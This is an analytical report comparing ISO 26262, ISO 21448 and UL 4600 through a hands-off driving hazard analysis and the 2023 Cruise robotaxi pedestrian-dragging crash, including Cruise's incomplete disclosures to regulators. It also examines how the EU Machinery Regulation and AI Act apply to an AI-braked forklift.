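Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which makes it QM. They also give a separate reason in their worksheet, calling the hazard "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only on suitable roads.

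These reasons don't fit together very well. If drivers could be trusted to refuse a bad offer, the hazard should have scored C0 or C1. Otherwise, their legal responsibility would not prevent the crash.

The exposure score is also questionable, and the paper doesn't explain it. ISO 26262 requires engineers to use the highest grade that a hazard receives in any driving situation. NHTSA's analysts considered 48 situations, but the Qualcomm worksheet shows only one, a road close to a motorway. A perception component is most likely to mistake the car's location there, but a hardware fault could cause the same error on any unsuitable road, and most cars spend far more than 10 per cent of their time on such roads. This would justify E4 and therefore ASIL B, although a driver on a village street would more easily see that the offer was wrong.

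Judging by NHTSA's results, another team could well have reached a higher grade. NHTSA identified six malfunctions of the function that determines the type of road, and four of them could lead to a hazard. Every hazard on its list rated at least ASIL B in a Level 2 car.

For ISO 21448, Abbaspour and colleagues again scored the hazard S2 and C2, but this first step does not score exposure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as requiring no further work on a hazard that is controllable in general or causes no harm. All other hazards need further work, including those outside the operational design domain. This matters here because the car is on a road the feature was not designed for.

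A hazard therefore goes forward only if its severity and controllability scores are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues apply that test in their worksheet, but they write "or" instead of "and" in their conclusion and their explanation of ISO 21448. The mistake doesn't affect their example, which passes either test, but under "or" a warning light that flickers uncontrollably and hurts nobody (S0, C3) would wrongly go forward.

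It also leads them to claim, too broadly, that hazards with a severity *or* controllability score of 1 have no counterpart under ISO 26262. Their own ASIL table assigns ASIL B to the combination of S3, E4 and C1. The claim holds only when both scores are 1.

Applying the ISO 21448 test to the ASIL table shows most clearly how the two standards differ. All 36 combinations in the table have severity and controllability scores above zero, so they all need further work under ISO 21448, but exactly half are rated QM.

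If a safety team sent only components rated ASIL A to D to the engineers who handle ISO 21448, the road detector, rated QM, would be left out. Nobody would then ask whether the training data included roads that merely look like motorways, or write a requirement for a second way to check the car's position. The team's records would still look complete, because ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for a QM component.

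### What ISO 21448 accepts

A hazard that goes forward may still be acceptable. The developers must set an acceptance criterion, the point where the risk would become unreasonable, and show that the remaining risk stays below it. Exposure matters again here, because the number of people hurt depends partly on how often cars use such roads.

Betschinske and colleagues list the main principles that ISO 21448 offers for setting the criterion:

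- The new system is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- It prevents more harm than it causes.
- Its developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- Any risk it adds is small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

The choice of principle can change what developers must do. A feature that already causes fewer crashes than human drivers might satisfy one principle, but the "reasonably practicable" principle could still require its developers to add a cheap second sensor.

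In the standard's own example, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find that limit, engineers divide the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the limit would be one unintended braking per 2 million kilometres. By the rule of three, test cars would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without an unintended braking to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this limit. Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce such testing and found none that could fully replace it.

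Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk of hands-off driving is above the acceptance criterion, without doing this calculation, so that they can show what would happen next. Their example therefore establishes that ISO 21448 requires someone to assess the risk, but not whether the feature would fail the assessment.

### From the cause to a new requirement

The Qualcomm team worked backwards from the collision through a tree of possible causes to find out why the component might misjudge the road. One branch ends in a latent learning problem, a flaw in what the model learned in training that stays hidden until certain conditions expose it. For example, if nearly every road with a central barrier in the training data was a motorway, the model may have learned to classify any road with a central barrier as a motorway.

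The remedy is to require "diverse sensing procedures" to make sure the car is inside the permitted area. Abbaspour and colleagues expand this into nine requirements, following ISO/PAS 8800. The component must combine at least GPS, camera and radar. It must classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin slowing down within a tenth of a second.

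Some of these requirements would be less useful here than they seem. The confidence threshold does not help if the component assigns high confidence to a wrong output, which is the most likely reason for the feature to offer hands-off driving when it shouldn't. Cameras and radar may not help much either, because the road also resembles a motorway in their data. The system would have to rely mostly on GPS and the map to distinguish between two roads that may be only a few metres apart.

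The accuracy figures also conflict. The component must produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, not one. Abbaspour and colleagues call the list a proof of concept. A team that copied it into a contract would have to decide which accuracy figure it meant.

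Qualcomm also has a commercial interest in the remedy, since it sells chips that process sensor data. But readers can check the central claim themselves against the ASIL table and the ISO 21448 test.

### Are the standards or the companies at fault?

The standards require both analyses. ISO 21448 has separate clauses on identifying hazards, evaluating risk and setting acceptance criteria, as well as one on dividing the work between companies (ISO, 2022). A team that skips these because of a QM rating is not following ISO 21448. Doing both analyses is also feasible. *Risk Assessment*, part of the documentation for the Autoware Foundation's open-source self-driving project, sets out one assessment for malfunctions and another for functional insufficiencies.

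So the fault lies mainly in practice, but it is hard to say how common the mistake is. Abbaspour and colleagues call the belief that QM components are free of ISO 21448 hazards a "persistent misunderstanding", but they offer no survey and name no company that made this mistake or product affected by it.

ISO 21448 borrows severity, exposure and controllability from ISO 26262, so an engineer who sees S2 and C2 on both worksheets might reasonably but wrongly assume that one analysis repeats the other. The borrowed terms also don't always fit. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that ISO 26262 defines exposure in relation to a "failure mode", although the hazards in ISO 21448 don't require a failure. It also finds that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", a term ISO 21448 uses in several other definitions.

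One option is to treat functional insufficiencies as faults and give them ASILs too. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 rejects this because insufficiencies and faults need different measures. It would not have helped here anyway, since S2, E2 and C2 would still have given QM. A simpler fix is to forbid using the ASIL column to decide which components need an ISO 21448 analysis, and to require that analysis in supplier contracts. Otherwise, a supplier who receives a specification marked QM may have no contractual reason to do the analysis.

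Regulators could also require the second analysis. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive without constant supervision, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. The regulation doesn't apply to Level 2 features, where the driver is supposed to be the safeguard.

### How much depends on the driver

The driver's attention affects the result under both standards. In ISO 26262, if the driver could not be relied on to correct the car, the controllability rating would change from C2 to C3, and the hazard's rating would rise from QM to ASIL A even at E2.

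The effect on the ISO 21448 assessment can be larger. Abbaspour and colleagues allow one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 kilometres per hour is one per 1,000 kilometres. Suppose that each one produces a bad offer, drivers accept half of the offers, and the car leaves its lane after one in ten acceptances. These last two figures are invented, but they show how the sum works:

*collisions per km = bad offers per km × share accepted × share where the car leaves its lane × share the driver fails to correct*

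If drivers fail to correct one lane departure in ten, there will be five collisions per million kilometres, and the feature would fail the paper's example target of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. If drivers miss only one in a hundred, the rate falls to half a collision per million kilometres, and the feature passes with the same perception component.

NHTSA faced the same uncertainty in its 2018 analysis and rated the hazards of Level 2 lane centring twice, once for an attentive driver and once for an inattentive one. Four of the five hazards rose from ASIL B to ASIL D when the driver was inattentive. The fifth, steering too sharply, was rated D in both cases. The agency included the inattentive driver because reports of people misusing Level 2 systems had made such misuse foreseeable.

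Its evidence on reaction times varied widely. One study found that a distracted driver takes about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration, while others suggested that attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and nearly 280 metres in ten.

Even these figures apply only when the driver gets a warning. In the hands-off case, the system may fail without one, which researchers call a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews several experiments on these failures. In one, when lane keeping failed silently, drivers who were busy with something else reacted more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving the car themselves.

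Simulator studies probably overestimate how well drivers intervene. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the researchers told participants that the system might make detection errors and that they would have to intervene, then sent the car towards a motorcycle in every automated trial. A commuter whose car has steered well for 200 journeys has much less reason to expect trouble.

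In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports. The same month a member of Congress urged the agency to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA was already examining crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) says that investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

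But the fact that a crash is being investigated doesn't establish its cause, and first reports can be wrong. Condon describes a crash in which a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Crash reports also can't show what share of errors drivers miss, because nobody counts the times a driver corrects the car and no crash follows.

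None of this evidence shows whether 90 per cent of drivers would correct the car in the Qualcomm example, as C2 implies. Still, there are two reasons to expect them to do worse than in ordinary Level 2 driving. They have to move their hands back to the wheel before they can steer, and they may not know that anything is wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues note that drivers may be unaware of the conditions that the feature needs. The offer to steer also suggests that those conditions are met, so drivers are relying for information on the component whose error they are supposed to catch. The driver may still be legally responsible, although a jury can assign part of the blame to the manufacturer, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

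Carmakers should therefore measure controllability by testing drivers with their hands off the wheel, on a road where the feature should not have started, and without telling them what to expect. They can also give drivers better information. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that alerts which adapt to the driver's mental state improve takeovers, but a car can only alert the driver to problems it detects. Projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen helps even when the car detects nothing wrong, and *From Awareness to Intent* cites a study in which it improved drivers' responses to silent failures. A driver who can see that the path crosses a lane marking has a reason to take the wheel without any warning from the car.

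## The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023: several rulebooks and several regulators

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when its software fails, so the software also has to handle the moments after a crash. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

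The crash is unusually well documented. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published two outside reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's report, and both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety engineering from their reviews. As a result, neither report shows whether Cruise had done the analyses that the car standards call for.

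### What the car did, second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car touched her. They come from Exponent and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which merges the timelines in the two reports.

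| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The software detects the woman and correctly classifies her as a pedestrian | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
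| −2.0 to −0.3 | The software tracks her and classifies her as a pedestrian only intermittently | About 18 to 19 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software detects an obstacle and sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, but the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
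| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a second stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The car dragged the woman because its software got the impact location wrong. The software inferred that location from her tracked position just before contact. By then she was so close that the car's bodywork hid everything except her raised leg from the lidars, and the software placed her beside the car. It therefore triggered an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of the way of traffic, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

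The car was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

A camera on the left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her because of a monitor intended to detect broken parts. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one rear wheel rotate differently from the others, and the software treated the difference as a system failure. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

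### Malfunction, insufficiency or design?

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Neither Exponent nor the regulators sorted the remaining problems by safety standard, so the second and third columns below are an interpretation of the evidence, not an official finding.

| What went wrong | Likely type | ISO standard that fits best |
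|---|---|---|
| The car sped up while the woman was in its lane | Unsafe design choice | ISO 21448 |
| The software did not consider that the Nissan might hit her | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| It lost track of her after the Nissan did so | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| It recorded a frontal impact as a side impact | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The map had a mislabelled lane edge | Arguably a malfunction | ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 |
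| The car drove on after hitting what might have been a person | Unsafe design choice | ISO 21448 |

ISO 21448 covers the unsafe design choices because they are flaws in the specification. Only the map error fits well under ISO 26262. Exponent traced the car's movement partly to this one bad lane edge, so the error is easier to classify as a systematic fault than a wrong training label is.

The last row matters most. Cruise's software treated a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the car had hit a pedestrian, so losing the classification "pedestrian" didn't change what the car did next. The designers had allowed for the object being a person, but they still let the car drive on after some side impacts, even though someone hit from the side can also fall under a car. Better perception would have prevented this dragging, but it wouldn't have changed the rule that let the car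 drive on after those impacts.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal government, describes the defect more narrowly. The car might pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. All 950 copies of the driverless software had the defect. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it wrote an update that would have kept the car where it was.

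Those distances are short for a large fleet. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet with this defect would have between 0.6 and six such collisions over that distance.

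Analysts applying ISO 21448 could have found the problem by asking where a person might be after the car hits them, since under the car is an obvious answer. They would not have needed to foresee the Nissan's part in the crash. Cruise employees might well have left a crash like this off any list of scenarios, because they described tracking a pedestrian through one as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

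### What UL 4600 would have added

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, especially vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who analysed the crash, led its drafting.

The central requirement of UL 4600 is a safety case. ISO 26262 requires one too, but mostly as a record of prescribed work. The company follows the steps and methods for the relevant ASIL, then assembles the results into an argument. Under UL 4600, the company starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and chooses its own methods of supporting it. The argument must address the standard's long lists of topics and common mistakes, and someone independent must assess the result. Work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can serve as evidence. Once the vehicle is in service,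 the company must keep measuring whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

Under UL 4600, the safety case for a driverless car has to show that the car is acceptably safe after an impact as well as before it. The standard does not prescribe a manoeuvre after a crash, such as always staying put, but Cruise would have had to justify letting the car move again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. An assessor could have asked what would happen if the software misidentified the side of the impact.

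The argument would also have to cover the people who support the car. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled hearing the bumps. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 deal mainly with the vehicle and its functions, so a company could follow both carefully and still have no good rule about who calls the emergency services.

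Even so, UL 4600 might not have prevented the dragging, because a safety case can rest on a false assumption that an assessor misses.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

The Cruise robotaxi more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds that a woman spent in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law tells a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect them. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation, and the word "potential" seems fair because the woman did clear the lane in time.

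Exponent compared the car with a human driver. At night, people take about two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard and, at this speed, a little over a second more to brake to a stop. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. This is the best argument in Cruise's favour, although Exponent made it before Koopman's paper appeared.

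A computer does not need two seconds to react, however. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. The car gave the command about half a second later. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, which implies that the car could have braked at any time in the 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact and still stopped short of her.

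Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. He says it excuses the acceleration because the software could predict so precisely where the woman would be, then excuses the collision because a human could not have reacted in time. They agree about the dragging, as Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

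Koopman's follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that Cruise could have prevented the dragging without better perception, either by having the car wait for remote confirmation before moving or by keeping a safety driver on board.

Cruise had a reason to get its cars out of the way. That August they had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, and the city had complained loudly. But those complaints were about cars that stood in traffic for minutes or hours, so waiting briefly after a collision for a person to look at the video would have added very little to the problem.

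### Who had authority over Cruise

Three agencies had power over the service. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of Cruise's service less than eight weeks before the crash. NHTSA, the federal regulator, collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it does not license robotaxi services.

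The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023) describes the two state agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping. The city could object to a permit but not withdraw one.

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video at its briefings that day and let it "speak for itself", but the results varied a good deal.

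| Recipient | What it learned from Cruise's briefing on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire agencies | They watched the full video and discussed the dragging | 3 October |
| NHTSA | The part of the video showing the dragging did not play, and nobody mentioned it | Later on 3 October |
| DMV | Nobody mentioned the dragging, and the two sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October |
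| CPUC | A caller said that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October |

The city agencies, which had the least power over Cruise, got the clearest account. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but internet problems had probably kept the DMV from seeing it properly. The firm could not be certain which video Cruise had used, and it did not interview any of the regulators.

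Cruise employees also said that the CPUC had declined an offer to see the video. The official who took the call denies in a sworn declaration that Cruise made such an offer (CPUC, 2023). The commission obtained the video only through a formal data request, as its analyst Dilgassa (2023) confirmed.

NHTSA had the opposite problem, since it had the video but an incomplete written record. Its rules required a report within one day describing events before, during and after the crash, and an update on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise left the dragging out of both reports. Cruise did not submit a report describing it until 3 November, a month after the crash.

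### The penalties

The DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives both unsafe performance and misrepresentation as grounds. Cruise never regained the permits, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

The fines came later:

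- **CPUC, June 2024:** $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days of withholding information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- **NHTSA, September 2024:** $1.5 million, plus at least two years of regular reports on operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.
- **Federal prosecutors, November 2024:** $500,000, under an agreement that suspends a criminal charge for three years while Cruise meets its conditions.

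These penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told regulators or left out. Nobody fined the company for the manoeuvre. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024).

The investigations differ on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to do so, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission deserves more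 weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding because Cruise had hired the firm.

No regulator ruled on whether the Cruise car should have slowed down for the woman in the crosswalk or braked when the Nissan hit her. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records five collisions with pedestrians, three with injuries, and notes that the car took avoiding action each time. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had issued its recall and stopped operating, but the recall changed only what the car did after a collision.

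### The rules in late 2026

In 2023 neither California nor the federal government required a robotaxi company to submit a safety case. California's 2018 rules did not require companies with a deployment permit to report crashes to the DMV, and the Cruise car was operating under such a permit. If a company broke the rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets that August, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet.

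The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main changes in the rules California adopted on 28 April 2026. Before deploying an ordinary driverless car, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also meet standards for its remote staff and answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather in which it operates, without suspending the permit.

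The DMV now also requires a safety case covering at least 14 areas, and will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the DMV rejected some commenters' objection that this goes further than the definition in UL 4600. A company with a good UL 4600 safety case may therefore need to add to it.

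To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the company has done enough testing to show no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury". The last phrase fits the dragging. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so the department has to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

Companies must now report crashes to the DMV whatever permit they hold, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for passenger services unchanged.

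Federal law still has no equivalent of the DMV's permit. Companies must meet the federal vehicle safety standards, report crashes under an amended version of the order that Cruise violated, and report safety defects. NHTSA has encouraged them for nearly a decade to publish their own voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them.

California's new rules can also conflict over whether a car should move after a crash. Companies must report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it, which gives them a reason to keep cars moving. Local officials can order robotaxis out of an emergency zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Such an order could reach a car standing over an injured person. The risk of "exacerbating injury" is a reason for that car to stay still, so the company's safety case should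 specify in advance which instruction takes priority.

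## A forklift that detects people: machinery law and the EU AI Act

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift with automatic emergency braking. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI does not recognise a person, and the emergency brake never engages. The driver brakes just in time. There is no warning, and no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

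Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argue that the Digital Omnibus on AI has left workers' safeguards uncertain by removing machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk duties apply directly.

When their article appeared in August 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governed new forklifts, and neither of the laws in dispute applied to them yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act's duties for AI in products start after that date.

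### What the Commission has to carry over

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, machinery belonged to Section A of Annex I, so the manufacturer of a forklift with a high-risk AI brake would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the Act's own requirements. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, a change the medical device industry also wanted but did not get. The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add the AI requirements to the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

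The delegated acts must ensure that the "relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, and of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, "are reflected". This is stronger than the rule for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the Act's technical requirements into account. The table shows what these provisions would mean for the forklift and what the Machinery Regulation already contains.

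| AI Act provision | What it would mean for the forklift | Closest rule in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Look for situations in which the detector misses people, and keep looking after sale | A risk assessment before sale, including foreseeable changes in self-evolving systems |
| Article 10, data | Check that the training images represent real workers and warehouses | No quality requirement, but the technical file must describe the data where sensors control safety |
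| Articles 11 and 13, documentation and instructions | Record how the detector was built and tell buyers about its limits | A technical file and instructions |
| Articles 12 and 19, logs | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | A record of safety decisions, kept for a year, for self-evolving systems |
| Article 14, human oversight | Let the driver understand and override the system | It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine |
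| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it | Protection against faults and tampering, but no accuracy requirement |
| Article 17, quality management | Run a documented system covering design, testing and data | Only if the manufacturer chooses an assessment based on its quality system |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on how the brake performs in use | Sample tests and complaint records where the risks justify them |
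| Article 73, incidents | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | A duty to tell the authorities about machines that present a risk |

The Machinery Regulation has rules on machine learning, including what a machine may change during its learning phase, so Ståhl and Romani go slightly too far when they write that it contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But several of these rules cover only "self-evolving" systems, and it is unclear whether the forklift's detector is one. The Regulation also does not require the detector to be accurate or its training data to be good, although inaccuracy and poor training data are the most likely reasons for missing a worker.

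Even if the detector counts as self-evolving, the record of its decisions would do little to help the driver in the ETUC's example. The manufacturer keeps the record to prove conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and that rule gives neither drivers nor safety representatives a right to see it.

The list of provisions to carry over also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets the duties of the deployer, usually the employer in a warehouse. Article 26 would have required the employer to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, to assign competent people to oversee it, and to monitor how it performs. These duties have no obvious place in machinery law, which regulates the people who make and sell machines. General workplace-safety law already requires employers to provide suitable equipment and training, which partly overlaps with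 Article 26, but it has no specific rule on monitoring a detector that misses people.

### Where the gap comes from

The dates show how much of the delay the transfer caused.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Act's duties for AI in products would have started under the 2024 timetable |
| 2 August 2028 | Those duties start for Section A products such as lifts, and the machinery delegated acts must apply by this date |

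Manufacturers will therefore sell forklifts under the new Machinery Regulation for about 18 months without having to meet any of the AI Act's requirements. The original timetable already left a gap of a little over six months. The other twelve months come from the general postponement of the rules on AI in products, which William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) also describes. The requirements for a lift with a learned door detector start just as late. Even without the transfer, the forklift's manufacturer would have had no high-risk duties before August 2028.

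The transfer took away no duties that would otherwise have applied in the next 20 months, so "limbo" is a better description of what might follow. The lift manufacturer's duties start automatically on 2 August 2028, but the forklift manufacturer's start then only if the Commission has written them and neither the European Parliament nor the Council has objected. Each has two months to object and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would have to notify them by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If the Commission misses the August deadline, machinery will have no high-risk AI requirements while lifts and toys do.

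Ståhl and Romani report that the Commission has started the work, but the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act by early December 2026. They want a timetable with milestones and a full account of how the Commission will carry over each safeguard. Their request is reasonable because the words "relevant" and "reflected" give the Commission a lot of discretion. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, is less concerned about the transfer. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

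The transfer might help workers in one respect. The AI Act exempts new units of models on sale before August 2028, but EU machinery law normally applies to each machine when it reaches the market, however old the model. Unless the delegated acts include a similar exemption, every new forklift would have to meet the AI requirements from the day they apply. Manufacturers will probably ask for the exemption, so unions should check the draft acts for it.

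### The interim presumption

Until the Commission cites machinery standards on high-risk AI, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards instead. Under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that follows those standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, is presumed to meet the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems".

This presumption currently helps a forklift manufacturer very little. The AI Act requirements are not yet in Annex III, so there is hardly anything to presume conformity with. EN 18286, the only AI Act standard in force by October 2026, has no test for whether a detector finds people. The presumption becomes useful in 2028, if the delegated acts are in force and the AI Act's technical standards are ready but the machinery standards are not. Ståhl and Romani also point out that a standard can explain how to meet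 a legal requirement but cannot create one.

Existing machinery standards will not fill the gap either. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that experts had reviewed about 670 of these standards for use under the new Regulation. The Commission will add restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer that follows an old forklift standard may therefore get the presumption of conformity for stability and brakes, but not for the network that controls when the forklift brakes.

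### The machinery industry's case

In September 2025 four European industry associations asked the Commission for more time. They represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling equipment, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Their paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), is mainly about uncertainty.

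The associations argued that a machine's functional safety depends on the deeper layers of its architecture. A manufacturer has to know early whether a notified body will assess the AI, because this affects its choice of hardware and software. The associations could not tell which systems the term "self-evolving" covered, and work on the official guide that might have clarified this had started late. Notified bodies and national authorities could interpret the law differently, which would distort the market and produce different levels of safety across the EU. The associations therefore wanted the assessment rules for AI delayed until at least 24 months after the guide had settled the question.

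The ETUC opposed this in November 2025, arguing that postponing assessment by notified bodies would create more uncertainty and more non-compliant machines, and that AI safety functions count as high-risk for good reason. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the AI request, without saying why, and kept the one on cybersecurity. Their later paper puts the cost of compliance at more than €1 million per machine platform, but that figure covers only cybersecurity.

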